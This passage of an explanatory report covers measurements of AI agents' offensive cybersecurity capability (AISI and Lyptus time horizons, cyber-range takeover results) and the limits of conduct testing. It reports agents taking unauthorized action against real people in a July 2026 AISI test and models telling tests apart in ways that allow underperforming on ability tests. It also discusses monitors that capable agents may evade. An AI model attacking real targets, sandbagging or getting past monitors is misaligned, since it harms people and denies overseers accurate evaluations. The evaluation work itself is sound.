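AISI also publishes time horizons for cybersecurity, using tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Its experts timed people on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI uses an 80% success rate and allows each agent only 2.5 million tokens per task.

The latest published figures show the same fast growth as in software, and the same shortage of long tasks:

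| Model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 16 minutes at 80% success |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | Lyptus Research | about 3 hours at 50% success |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | succeeded every time on all six |

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus tested its tasks with ten security professionals.

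The six longest tasks in AISI's suite take experts eight to 12 hours. Even if a model completed all six, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds on more than 61% of such tasks. So Mythos Preview's results can't confirm an 80% horizon of eight hours or rule out one of several days.

A long horizon is worrying even with the token limit, but a short one doesn't show that a well-funded attacker would fail, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's larger simulations, agents used up to 100 million tokens and would probably have improved further with more. Without the limit, though, the test would saturate completely and AISI could not calculate horizons for the newest models.

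Those larger simulations, called cyber ranges, are closer to a real attack. An agent starts with access to a small company network and has to take it over in many steps, 32 in one of the ranges. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But nobody was defending these networks. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the security team, who might then prevent the other four.

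Access to a model matters as much as its ability. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that anyone can download. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable downloadable model for cyberattacks when it ran its tests, was four to seven months behind the best restricted models, compared with six to ten months for earlier downloadable models. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the newer gap puts a downloadable model's horizon at about a third to a half of the longest one. If an assessment clears a powerful model because few people can use it, that reason may hold for only about half a year.

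### Ability and conduct

Time horizons don't show whether an agent would attempt harm. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* separates tests of what models can do from tests of whether they will misbehave given the chance. Assessors could partly set aside whether a model would misbehave while horizons were short, but they need to answer that question for a model that might be able to do serious harm.

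An incident at AISI itself shows why. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026, when they had internet access and some safety filters were off. When AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up report in October, telling the model that its target was a real person did not make it attack less often. A horizon measured the day before the test could not have predicted this behavior, because an agent that kept to its instructions could have had the same horizon.

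Tests of an agent's conduct can miss rare misconduct. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 30 times in scenarios where it could commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die, and it did none of these. With 95% confidence, this result rules out only misconduct rates above about 10% in such scenarios. A company that runs an agent millions of times needs to know about much rarer behaviour.

Models may also behave better in a test because they recognize it as one. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of conduct and 36 tests of ability. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, recent models could increasingly tell tests of conduct from tests of ability, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Good conduct in a test is therefore less reassuring, and a model can more easily underperform only on tests of ability.

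An assessor can also argue that safeguards would stop an agent even if it attempted harm. METR has built a monitor for its own evaluations that checks each action and can block it. The September 2026 note on the monitor sets out the claims that must be true for it to work, the evidence for each and the remaining gaps. Assessors can test such a safeguard by instructing a capable agent to get past it and counting how often it succeeds. They have to repeat the test with each stronger model, because an agent with a longer horizon may find ways around a monitor that stopped earlier agents.
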